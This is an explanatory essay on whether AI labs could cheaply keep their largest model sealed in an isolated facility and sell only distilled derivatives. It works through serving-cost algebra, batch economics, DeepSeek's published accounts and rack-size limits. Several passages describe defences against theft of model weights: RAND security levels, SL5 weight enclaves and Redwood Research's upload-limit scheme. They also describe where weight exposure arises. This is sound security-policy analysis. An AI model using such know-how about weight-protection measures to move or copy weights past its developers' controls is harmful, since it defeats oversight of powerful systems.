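# Serving costs and the case for selling smaller AI models while the largest is kept sealed

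## The proposal to seal the largest model, and why it is said to be cheap

A sealed teacher is an AI model that its developer keeps in an isolated facility and never sells. The developer uses it to help train smaller models, and sells those. The arrangement is a defence against theft. A company's most capable model is the one a foreign intelligence service would most like to have, and a model without customers can be protected by security measures that would make a popular product unusable. The obvious objection is that the company would give up revenue from its best product. The usual answer is that very large models are so expensive to run that developers already prefer to sell smaller ones, so they would lose little by sealing the largest.

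### Why a model with customers is hard to guard

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage conservatively assumes that a leading model has a trillion weights. A file of that many weights takes up a few terabytes and could fit on a portable hard drive.

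According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief who copies a model's weights file needs only two more things to use the model. One is enough computing power to run it, and the other is the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which the thief might work out from the file itself. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief avoids that training cost, and also escapes the developer's monitoring and its power to close an account. A leak can't be undone, and by RAND's count it had already happened to at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two.

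Customers never have direct access to the model's weights. They send text to the developer's machines, which run it through the model and send text back. Engineers call this serving the model. Brundage points out that almost no use of AI requires direct access to the weights, even among a lab's own researchers. The danger comes from the machines that hold the weights and the people who maintain those machines.

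Serving a model to customers multiplies both the copies of its weights and the staff who look after the machines holding them. Every group of chips that answers requests needs a complete copy of the weights in its memory. One copy can serve many customers at once, but past some limit the developer has to load another. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that one copy can handle 2,000 requests at a time and that 400,000 arrive together at the busiest hour. The developer then needs 200 copies, probably in several data centres, each with its own administrators and repair staff.

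Some of those data centres may belong to other companies. In October 2023, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reach some customers through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, according to *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*, an article by the security vendor AISLE. Labs do not generally publish how many machines hold a given model, so any figure for a current one would be a guess.

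Weight exposure here means the number of machines, sites and people through which someone could copy a model's weights. Commercial models usually have to be online and available nearly all the time, which RAND notes makes them harder to isolate. RAND still treats the weights as defensible, since most uses never need to read them in full and a developer can therefore put them behind interfaces that resist copying.

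### Tokens, teachers and students

Models read and write in tokens. By RAND's rule of thumb, three English words make about four tokens. Serving a request has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the customer's text and can process all of its tokens together. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If a customer pastes in a 3,000-word contract and asks for a 150-word summary, the request involves roughly 4,000 tokens of prefill and 200 of decode. The prefill might take a single pass through the model's weights, while the decode ordinarily takes about 200. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* guesses that most of the tokens a model handles are ones it reads.

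Distillation is the usual way to get a small model to behave like a large one. The developer trains the small model, the student, on outputs from the large model, the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes the method as a cheap way to transfer skills with little loss of performance. LawAI explains that distillation traditionally meant training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible output, which carry more information than the single correct answer. People now also use the term for the simpler practice of training a model on a stronger model's written answers. If the teacher were sealed, the developer could train the student inside the facility and then move it out, or take the teacher's text out and train the student elsewhere.

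A derivative is any smaller or cheaper model that a developer has trained using a larger one. Derivatives are ordinary products, and the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models as an example in testimony to the US Senate. Google distills them from larger Gemini models and sells them as the fast, low-cost option.

### What counts as sealed

A sealed model's weights must stay in a facility that no outside network reaches, and nobody outside may send the model requests. Only teaching material or finished derivatives leave the building. The derivatives then go to ordinary data centres, where they face ordinary risks.

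The full proposal does not seem to have a standard published statement. The closest thing to a design for the facility is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the highest of RAND's five security levels. Its network has no external connections and no component that the public can reach. Within the network, the most sensitive models sit in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, where hardware limits the rate at which data can leave so that copying out the weights would take impractically long. Lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues do not suggest selling models derived from the protected ones, and they consider a protected model's outputs worth stealing because a rival could distill from them. The sealed model's purpose in the proposal is to produce such outputs for training smaller models, so its owner would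 have to choose carefully which ones to let out.

An unreleased model can be far from sealed. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes how the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months in internal use before they go on sale, while company staff test them and work with them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds of internal model, including versions without safety guardrails and versions with access to the systems that train other models. The essay puts the leading companies' security at roughly the third of RAND's levels, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not states. An unreleased model's weights may also be highly exposed because the model runs on a great many machines. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a company sells a "mini" model ten times cheaper than its flagship, withholds the next flagship from the public, and fills three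 huge data centres with copies of the withheld model to produce training data.

Sealing a model also differs from selling it to a short list of approved customers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly got into the model on the day the programme began, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Using a model is less serious than having its weights, but a model with even a few customers must give them a way to reach it, which a sealed teacher does not need. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists five settings in which RAND says weights need protection. Sealing removes two of them, the public service and copies installed on customers' own premises, but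 leaves training, research and internal use.

Some researchers would rather secure the largest model better than seal it, so that customers can still use it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes an inner data centre that holds the strong model and an outer one that deals with the public. Both hold a weak model, trained to imitate the strong one, whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inner centre writes each answer and sends out only a compressed record of where it departs from what the weak model would have predicted. The outer centre uses its own copy of the weak model to rebuild the full text. So little data needs to leave the inner centre that the developer can cap uploads, perhaps tightly enough to make stealing the weights over the network hopeless. Redwood's post estimates a chance of about 25 percent that this would force thieves to break in physically, at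 low cost to the developer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) pursues the same aim with purpose-built facilities for running trained models. Sealing, by contrast, gives up some use of the model in order to defend it. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states.

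### The argument in four premises

The case that this sacrifice is small runs as follows.

1. Very large models cost much more to serve than smaller ones.
2. A smaller derivative keeps most of the largest model's commercial value.
3. Labs therefore already sell derivatives and not their largest models.
4. Sealing a model that is not for sale adds little cost.

The conclusion is that a sealed teacher is cheap to adopt. The accounting behind it is simple:

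cost of sealing = (profit from selling every model − profit from selling only derivatives) + extra cost of isolation

If large models are expensive to serve and their derivatives sell nearly as well, the bracketed term is close to zero. It could even be negative if the chips that would have served the large model earn more elsewhere. If isolating a model that has no customers is also cheap, the total cost is small. The claim about what labs already do is meant as evidence that the companies have done this calculation themselves and reached the same answer.

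At the end of 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the large Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. The article argues that a lab has little reason to ship an Opus-sized model if it can move most of that model's ability into a smaller one. These prices include Anthropic's margin, so they are only a rough guide to serving costs. Anthropic said that 3.5 Sonnet beat 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks, at a fifth of the price. But Sonnet was also newer, so this comparison doesn't show that a small model can keep up, at least commercially, with the larger model it learned from, as the argument requires.

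Commenters raised the same idea in mid-2026 under *Model access for third-parties*, a post about the gap between the models lab employees can use and those available to outsiders. One doubted that AI companies could keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. Another replied that further training and distillation might be enough, because the models on sale would keep getting better and cheaper even if outsiders no longer got the largest one.

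Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had made an early and much fuller statement of the incentive in January 2025, in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Branwen was answering *Scaling inference*, a post that predicted frontier models would cost about a thousand times more to deploy than expected. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, writes out long stretches of working before it answers, so its decode costs are high. Branwen thought that much of the point of such a model was "to generate training data for the next model". Simon Willison (2025) quoted the passage on his blog that month.

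The model tries a hard problem many times, and most attempts fail. When one reaches the right answer, the developer removes the dead ends from that attempt and trains the next model on what remains. That model needs less searching to solve similar problems, so it can take on harder ones, and the cycle repeats. The developer ends up with a very strong model, which it can turn into smaller and cheaper ones for everyday work.

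Branwen then argued that if deployment really costs a thousand times more, the developer has a reason not to deploy at all. It can keep its chips on training and distill the gains into later models until a better one costs a hundred times more to run, then ten times, then less than the original. Outsiders might never see the models in between. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to sell o1-pro, the costliest version. All this was conjecture about OpenAI's thinking, based on prices and public remarks, and theft plays no part in it. The comment is useful to the case for sealing because its reasoning is purely commercial. If a lab would keep its largest model off the market for profit alone, the lost sales are not a cost of security.

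A lab that seals its largest model still has to pay to isolate it. RAND says isolation is hard because customers want the model online at every hour. A sealed model has no outside customers, so there is reason to expect a modest bill. Thiergart and colleagues add that as labs approach the full automation of AI research, more of a frontier model's value comes from work inside the company, which would make the lack of customers matter less. Brundage, though, says the main burden of security is the delay it imposes on research and products, and a lab's researchers will want to use its best model whether or not anybody else can buy it.

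## What it costs to generate a token

The first premise of the argument is that very large models cost much more to serve than smaller ones. A developer's cost per token is roughly the time its chips spend on that token multiplied by the cost of the chips per second. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and earlier worked on AI hardware at Google, estimated that time with a few lines of algebra in an April 2026 blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. The algebra supports the premise, but a model has two sizes, the number of weights it contains and the number it uses for any one token, and they affect the cost in different ways.

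### What the chips do in one step

Decode takes one pass through the model's weights for each new token. In every pass, the chips fetch the weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to each chip, and multiply them by numbers that represent the text. They have to fetch the weights again each time because the processor itself can hold only a small fraction of a large model.

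The chips can process many requests, called a batch, in the same pass, which generates one new token for each request. They fetch the weights once for the whole batch, but they must also fetch each request's KV cache, a record of its earlier tokens. The model uses the earlier text to choose each new token, and the cache saves it from processing all that text again. A KV cache is normally useful only to the request it came from.

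A dense model uses every weight to produce every token. Many of the largest models are sparse, or mixture-of-experts, models. In each layer of a sparse model, most of the weights are divided into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. The other experts are idle for that token, but the next token may use them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

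With those terms in place, the time for one decode step has two parts.

compute time = batch × 2 × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed

memory time = (bytes of weights + batch × context length × KV bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

The 2 is there because each weight needs a multiplication and an addition. Context length means the number of tokens the request has accumulated so far, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can fetch data. Chips can calculate and fetch at the same time, so the step lasts at least as long as the slower of the two jobs:

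step time ≥ the larger of compute time and memory time

The compute time depends only on the active parameters, but the memory time depends on all the weights, because the tokens in a large batch together use nearly every expert. The formula ignores the time chips spend passing results to one another and the arithmetic for attention over earlier tokens, so real steps take longer. Pope uses the formula as a lower limit and says it still predicts a good deal about how companies run their models.

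### Why requests have to share

The cost of a token is the step time multiplied by what the chips cost per second, divided by the batch size. Compute time and the time to read KV caches both grow in proportion to the batch, so their cost per token stays constant. The time to read the weights is the same for one request as for a thousand, so its cost per token falls as more requests join the batch.

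A model with few users is therefore very expensive to run per token. Pope estimated that failing to batch can make each token up to a thousand times more expensive, because the chips would spend almost all their time fetching weights instead of calculating. As the batch grows, the cost per token drops steeply, then flattens out once calculation takes longer than fetching. After that, waiting to collect a bigger batch saves little, so Pope doubted that a "slow mode" for patient customers would be much cheaper.

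The point where the curve flattens is easy to find if KV caches are small enough to ignore. Set the time to read the weights equal to the time to calculate with them:

total parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth = batch × 2 × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed

and solve for the batch:

break-even batch = (bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

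Everything in the first bracket depends on the hardware and the number format. It comes to about 300 on most AI chips, and Pope says it has stayed fairly stable over several generations because arithmetic speed and bandwidth have risen together. At the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, had derived the same expression for dense models, where the second bracket equals 1. Erdil's specifications for NVIDIA's H100 chip give 303. So the rule of thumb is

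break-even batch ≈ 300 × total parameters ÷ active parameters

In practice, Pope adds, operators double or triple that, since real hardware falls short of its specifications.

The rule contains a ratio of sizes and no size as such. A sparse model with a trillion parameters needs exactly as many simultaneous requests as one with ten trillion if both use the same fraction of their weights per token. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is 18, which gives a break-even batch of about 5,400. (Pope's lecture arrives at 2,400 because it takes the model to use 32 of its 256 experts. DeepSeek's own figure is 8.)

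For a very small batch, the formula overstates the cost of sparse models, because the chips have to fetch only the few experts that a lone user's token needs. Erdil accounts for this. If each token uses one expert in *s*, picked at random, the chance that a batch of *b* requests leaves a given expert idle is (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*. For DeepSeek-V3, which uses one expert in 32, a batch of 100 requests involves about 96 percent of the experts. The correction therefore shrinks quickly as the batch grows, but for a single user it cuts the penalty from several thousandfold to about 300-fold.

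A large company can readily attract a few thousand simultaneous requests. Pope compares the system to a railway on which a train leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. With 2,000 requests on each train, one system produces about 128,000 tokens per second. Google's announcements, as Pope remembered them, had put the worldwide traffic of its Gemini models at hundreds of millions of tokens per second, roughly a thousand times as much. A leading lab can therefore fill the batch for its main product, but it could have trouble doing so for an expensive model that only a few customers want.

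### What total parameters buy

A sparse model can grow without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each token. Zhao and colleagues report that training takes 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3, which is sparse, compared with 394 billion for the dense Qwen-72B and 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 has nine times as many parameters as Qwen-72B but needs about a third less arithmetic per token, so ranking the three models by total size would put their serving costs in the wrong order.

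The extra weights improve the model even though most are idle at any moment. Pope cites an older experiment in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters did as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. That design needs many more weights to cut computation by a factor of three or four, though newer designs may do better. Pope still thought the tradeoff worthwhile for a company with enough users to share the cost of reading the additional weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of DeepSeek's two next-generation models did much better on questions of knowledge, and attributes this to its capacity to retain more from training. The smaller model still beat the best earlier open model on code and mathematics.

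DeepSeek has kept raising the ratio of total to active parameters in its models. The ratio was about 11 in V2 and 18 in V3, and is 33 in V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that activates either 8 or 16 billion of them. DeepSeek reports that this model has about as much knowledge as V4-Pro, although it scored lower on LongBench-V2, a test of work with long documents (45.2 against 51.5). By the rule of thumb, such models need batches of 10,000 to 20,000 to break even.

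People who argue for sealing the largest model often overlook the difference between active and total parameters. Given enough customers, active parameters determine the cost of a token. Total parameters determine how much memory the developer must set aside before it can serve anybody, and how many customers must share the model to cover the cost of that memory. A gigantic model could therefore cost little per token, as long as it is sparse and has enough customers.

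### Two models on one rack

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips with links fast enough for them to act as one machine. NVIDIA lists it with 13.4 terabytes of HBM and 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The company gives two speeds for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, 1,440 and 720 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second). The lower speed is the right one for ordinary calculation, and it agrees with the 10,000 trillion operations per second per chip in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a data sheet from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs a very large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own and a retail customer $4.00 an hour to rent. For the whole rack, that is $134 an hour to own or $288 to rent.

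Suppose a developer has two hypothetical sparse models. The large one has 10 trillion total parameters and 1.3 trillion active, and the small one has 1 trillion total and 0.1 trillion active. Each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 5 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Time to read all weights once | 8.7 ms | 0.87 ms |
| Break-even batch | about 2,400 | about 3,100 |
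| Compute time per token | 3.6 µs | 0.28 µs |
| Compute cost per million tokens, rack owned | $0.13 | $0.01 |
| Compute cost per million tokens, rack rented | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Cost per million tokens with a batch of 100, rack owned | $3.20 | $0.32 |

In the large model's column, reading 5 terabytes of weights at 576 terabytes per second takes 8.7 milliseconds. Each token takes 2 × 1.3 trillion operations, which the rack does in 3.6 millionths of a second at 720 PFLOP/s. A million tokens therefore take 3.6 seconds on a machine that costs just under 4 cents a second.

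The large model costs 13 times as much per token as the small one, which is the ratio of their active parameters, so Premise 1 holds in that sense. But a million tokens cost only 13 cents on the large model and one cent on the small one. These figures are minimums, and real costs are several times higher. The small model needs the bigger batch because it is sparser.

The row for a batch of 100 shows the cost of serving an unpopular product. Both models cost more than 20 times their minimum, and the larger costs ten times as much as the smaller, which matches the ratio of their total parameters. A lab that expected few requests for its largest model would have good reason not to sell it.

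The calculation so far leaves out the KV cache, which can matter more than the weights. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token of context, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 and Qwen-2.5 72B stores 327, so cache size depends on the model's design and only loosely on its parameter count. Suppose both invented models match DeepSeek-V3. A request with 5,000 tokens of context then has a cache of 0.35 gigabytes, and reading it takes 0.6 microseconds of the rack's time. That adds little to the large model's time but is twice the small model's compute time, so the cost gap between them narrows from thirteenfold to roughly five- or sixfold.

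At 100,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel or a coding agent's working history, each request's cache takes up 7 gigabytes. The memory left after loading the weights fits about 1,200 such requests with the large model and 1,840 with the small one, so neither reaches its break-even batch. Each step takes 23 milliseconds to read the entire memory. A million tokens therefore cost about $0.72 with the large model and $0.47 with the small one, a ratio of only about 1.5. This estimate still leaves out the arithmetic for attention over the context, which Erdil finds can become the main cost in DeepSeek's design at around ten thousand tokens. It also assumes that both models' caches are the same size. If the small model's cache were much smaller, the model would regain most of its cost advantage.

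Erdil compares two real models, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Mistral Large 2 is dense and has 123 billion parameters, less than a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's total. At 100,000 tokens of context, it must read 36 gigabytes of cache for each token it writes, which alone costs about $6 per million tokens on H100 chips at $2 an hour. Erdil expected the larger DeepSeek-V3 to be about six times cheaper at such context lengths when run slowly.

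### How much slower a large model is

Customers care about speed as well as price, and speed is limited because the chips must read the weights once before a request can get its next token. On this rack, that caps the large model at about 115 tokens per second for each user and the small one at about 1,150. Adding users doesn't slow the service much at first, because the weights take the same time to read. The cap holds even when there are few users, except for sparse models with almost none.

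The tenfold difference in caps overstates the difference users would notice. Pope points out that an operator wants to fill the memory it has paid for, with weights or KV caches, and read all of it once per step. Reading it all takes around 20 milliseconds on many generations of hardware. A small model whose rack is full of customers' caches will therefore run at the same pace as a large model with fewer customers. The operator can run smaller batches to go faster, at a higher price per token. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentioned coding products that charge six times as much for tokens that arrive two and a half times as fast.

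Erdil considered shortening the time it takes to read the weights by dividing them among many more chips, so that each has less to read. But the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model. Each exchange takes some millionths of a second however little data it carries, and the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. Past a certain point, another chip adds more delay than it removes.

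Erdil solved for the best number of chips. At that number, and for a big enough model, the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to

(number of layers)^(2/3) × (bytes of weights)^(1/3)

Designers usually make larger models deeper as well as wider. In one well-known family of dense models, the number of layers grew with about the fourth root of the parameter count. At that rate, the exponents add up to one half (2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3), so the time per token grows with the square root of the model's size. A dense model ten times larger takes about three times as long to generate each token.

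The rule is crude but fits the measurements well. Google's dense PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling the smallest model's time by the square root of the parameter count gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil also started from the 400 tokens per second that providers reached with Llama 3 8B and predicted 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, in line with what customers were getting in 2024. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, because the simple version of the rule leaves out several factors that should make large models even slower.

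The square-root rule is for dense models. For sparse ones, Erdil built a fuller simulation of H100 chips, in which DeepSeek-V3 reached a top speed of 215 tokens per second, compared with 189 for Llama 3 70B and 122 for Llama 3.1 405B. Those speeds assume a single user, no concern for cost, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Speculative decoding seems to favour large models. It raised the simulated speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher cost, while the 70-billion-parameter version went from 69 to 95.

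The same simulation contains the best evidence for premise 1, and it comes from a sparse model. Erdil chose the settings that providers would use if customers valued speed highly. DeepSeek-V3 then cost $1.10 per million tokens and Llama 3 70B cost $0.27, at similar speeds of 116 and 107 tokens per second. DeepSeek-V3 cost about four times as much even though it has about half as many active parameters, because its batch was only 247 requests, far below its break-even point of about 5,400. Generating tokens that quickly requires small batches, so the cost of reading all 671 billion parameters is split among few requests. Total parameter count stops affecting the cost only when there are many customers and they are willing to wait.

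Measurements show the same trade. SemiAnalysis runs the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which has the same design as V3, on different machines and publishes the costs. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens on H100 chips cost $0.59 when each user got 54 per second. At 100 per second the price was $2.18, and the output of each chip had fallen from 554 tokens per second to 149, according to a related SemiAnalysis page. On the GB200 rack the cost rose only from $0.08 to $0.11 over the same range. (These figures count the tokens a model reads along with those it writes, so they look low beside Erdil's.)

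### DeepSeek's accounts

Labs rarely reveal what serving costs them, but DeepSeek did in March 2025, when it published a description of its online service. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces that description, which covers V3 and R1 together over 24 hours at the end of February. DeepSeek ran both models on servers with eight H800 chips each. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

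DeepSeek spread each copy of the model over many servers, with different experts on different chips. A sparse model needs a very large batch to give each expert enough tokens to work on, and a single server would run short of memory and bandwidth long before reaching that size. Each layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from, and DeepSeek duplicated 32 of them to even out the load, for a total of 288. For decode, it used groups of 18 servers, or 144 chips, with two of these experts per layer on each chip. For prefill, it used groups of four servers, with nine per layer on each chip. Every chip also held the expert that all tokens use. At each layer, the system sent each token's data to the chips with the right experts and collected the results.

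Over the 24 hours, DeepSeek's customers sent 608 billion tokens and received 168 billion. The company had already processed 56 percent of the incoming tokens for earlier requests and could reload the results from disk. The service used 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak, and at night DeepSeek lent some of them to its researchers. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, running the service for the day would have cost $87,072.

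The published speeds show how that bill divides between input and output tokens. Each server generated about 14,800 tokens per second in decode or processed about 73,700 per second in prefill. At those rates, generating 168 billion output tokens takes 131 servers a full day, and processing 608 billion input tokens takes 96. The total of 227 matches DeepSeek's reported average, so the figures are at least consistent with one another. A million output tokens cost about $0.30 and a million input tokens about $0.06.

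DeepSeek's figures also support the theory of batches. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a decode group generating 266,000 tokens per second must have been handling between 12,000 and 13,000 requests at once. That is a little over twice the model's break-even batch of about 5,400, and within the range that Pope says is normal.

The cost was well above the theoretical minimum. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, in theory enough to generate 27,000 DeepSeek-V3 tokens. Each of DeepSeek's chips generated 1,850 tokens per second in decode, about 7 percent of that. KV caches account for part of the shortfall, because the average output token had almost 5,000 tokens of context. Much of the rest probably comes from communication between servers. Zhao and colleagues calculated that even if the chips computed instantly, sending data to the experts and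 back through all 61 layers would take 14.76 milliseconds per token over the network DeepSeek used. That limits each customer to 67 tokens per second, three times the speed they got. The links inside a GB200 rack would in theory raise the limit to about 1,200, and later racks improve on this further.

DeepSeek calculated that selling all the day's tokens at R1's prices would have brought in $562,027, more than six times the cost. That would be a little more than $200 million a year, as The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reported. Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and the company gave discounts at night. The cost figures are more useful than the revenue estimate, and others have come close to them. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025),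 a team using open-source software on 12 servers of H100s reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server. Its test used uniform inputs of 2,000 tokens, an easier load than DeepSeek's live traffic.

These accounts also offer rare evidence of how exposed model weights are at a large service. If DeepSeek ran all its servers in groups of the stated sizes, it had an average of about seven decode groups and 24 prefill groups running, each with a complete set of weights for one of the two models. That is about 31 copies on more than 1,800 chips. Each copy is spread across many servers, so no single server holds all of it. A sealed model would have no public traffic and could do without most of those copies.

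Measurements from the later GB200 rack give a more realistic cost for the two invented models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each chip generated 13,386 DeepSeek tokens per second, about a tenth of the limit set by its 4-bit arithmetic. If the invented models also reached about a tenth of their limit on a rack their developer owned, a million output tokens would cost about $1.35 from the large model and 10 cents from the small one. Renting the chips would roughly double both costs, and faster service would raise them further.

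## Whether larger racks make giant models cheap to serve

The worst cost figures for large models come from servers with eight chips. Erdil's simulation assumed H100 servers. In SemiAnalysis' tests at 100 tokens per second, a GB200 rack ran DeepSeek R1 for a twentieth of the cost on H100s. The first premise of the case for sealing may therefore hold only for 2024 hardware. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the computing behind AI models, predicted that the new racks would make prices for large models collapse. Nesov called this a one-time correction, because H100 servers had linked too few chips for the models labs could by then afford to train.

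### Why experts need to share a rack

A scale-up system is a group of chips that works as one machine, such as an eight-chip H100 server or a 72-chip GB200 rack. Reiner Pope explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture why the size of these systems matters so much for sparse models.

When a model's experts are on different chips, as in DeepSeek's service, any token may need any expert, so every chip must be able to send data to every other chip. In NVIDIA's rack, cables connect each chip to switches in the middle, so data can reach any chip from any other in two hops.

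Data leaving the rack goes through a network card to a switch at the top of the rack, perhaps on to a switch for the whole data centre, and then through the same equipment in reverse. This network typically has about an eighth of the bandwidth of the links inside the rack. If an operator splits one layer's experts between two racks, about half the data has to cross the slower network, and the fast links sit idle until those transfers finish.

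Limited space for cables makes it hard to apply the obvious remedy, which is to connect more chips with fast links. Doubling the number of chips in a rack doubles the number of cables that must fit through the same space, and cables can bend only so far. The rack also has to handle its own weight, power and cooling. Pope said the increase from eight chips to 72 came mostly from deciding to design whole racks instead of trays, but the next increase needs a much harder physical design.

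DeepSeek spread its experts across servers, so data had to cross the slower network between them twice in nearly every layer. Customers got only about 20 tokens per second.

### Putting racks in a line

A model too big for one rack can run on several racks in a line, called a pipeline. The first rack holds the first group of layers with all their experts, the second rack holds the next group, and so on. The heavy traffic between experts therefore stays inside each rack, and a token's data moves to the next rack only once per group of layers.

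Pope compared the time that data spends on the two kinds of link:

time on fast links ÷ time on slow links = 2 × experts per token × layers per rack ÷ 8

The 2 accounts for the trip to the experts and back, and the 8 is the difference in bandwidth. A model like DeepSeek-V3, with eight routed experts per token and about 30 layers on each of two racks, gives a ratio of 60, so the slow links are used very little.

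Splitting a model across a pipeline of four racks cuts the weights each rack holds to a quarter, but it doesn't reduce the memory each rack needs for KV caches. Each rack stores caches for only a quarter of the layers, but it must store them for four batches of requests, because keeping all four racks busy takes four batches at once. The operator therefore also needs four times as many simultaneous customers.

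A pipeline doesn't make the model faster either. Chips within one rack can read their weights for a token at the same time, but the racks in a pipeline work on it one after another. Each hop between racks also adds a delay, which Pope put at a few milliseconds while warning that the guess could be wrong by a factor of ten. That guess is probably too high, because DeepSeek's data crossed between servers about 120 times per pass through the model, and at the speeds its customers saw, each crossing must have taken less than a millisecond.

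According to Pope, pipelines solve the memory capacity problem and larger scale-up systems help with bandwidth. Bandwidth per chip grows perhaps 1.5 to 2 times per generation, but the move from servers to racks raised the number of chips reading in parallel about eightfold.

### Nesov's ceiling on model size

In 2026 Nesov combined these limits to estimate how large a model each generation of hardware, such as the GB200 rack, could serve at a speed customers would accept.

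A stack of HBM on a GB200 holds 24 gigabytes and delivers about a terabyte per second, so reading all of it takes 24 milliseconds. Every stack in the rack works in parallel, and the rack's whole memory therefore takes 24 milliseconds too. (NVIDIA's totals for the rack give 23.)

Nesov chose a speed of 80 tokens per second, which leaves 12.5 milliseconds per token. Nesov also assumed that speculative decoding makes generation three times faster, so a pass can take 37.5 milliseconds.

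Half of the memory holds weights and the other half KV caches. A token has to wait while each rack in the pipeline reads its weights, which takes half the full read time per rack. It waits less for the caches, because each rack reads only those of the requests it is working on. With two racks, that is half of the caches at a time. However long the pipeline, the waits for caches add up to half of one full read, so

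time for one pass = (number of racks + 1) × time to read the memory ÷ 2

One GB200 rack needs 24 milliseconds, two need 36 and three need 48. Two is the most that fits within 37.5.

Two racks have about 27 terabytes of memory. If half of that holds weights, and each 4-bit weight takes half a byte, the largest model that fits has about 27 trillion parameters. Under these assumptions, the maximum parameter count, in trillions, equals the pipeline's memory in terabytes.

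| System | Year of wide use | Memory per system | Time to read it | Systems in pipeline | Ceiling on total parameters | Size that training budgets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3T | 1.4T |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1T | 4.2T |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27T | 7.2T |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20T | 10T |
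| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83T | 30T |
| Rubin Ultra Kyber rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442T | 240T |

The years are Nesov's, and the later ones are forecasts. The memory figure for Kyber is conservative, because Tom's Hardware reported a terabyte for each of the rack's 144 chips when NVIDIA showed the hardware in March 2026.

Larger racks explain only some of the growth. The GB300 and Rubin racks have the same number of chips and the same amount of memory, yet Rubin's ceiling is four times higher because its memory is almost three times faster. The GB300 has a lower ceiling than the GB200 because NVIDIA added memory without making it faster, so reading a second rack's memory would take too long.

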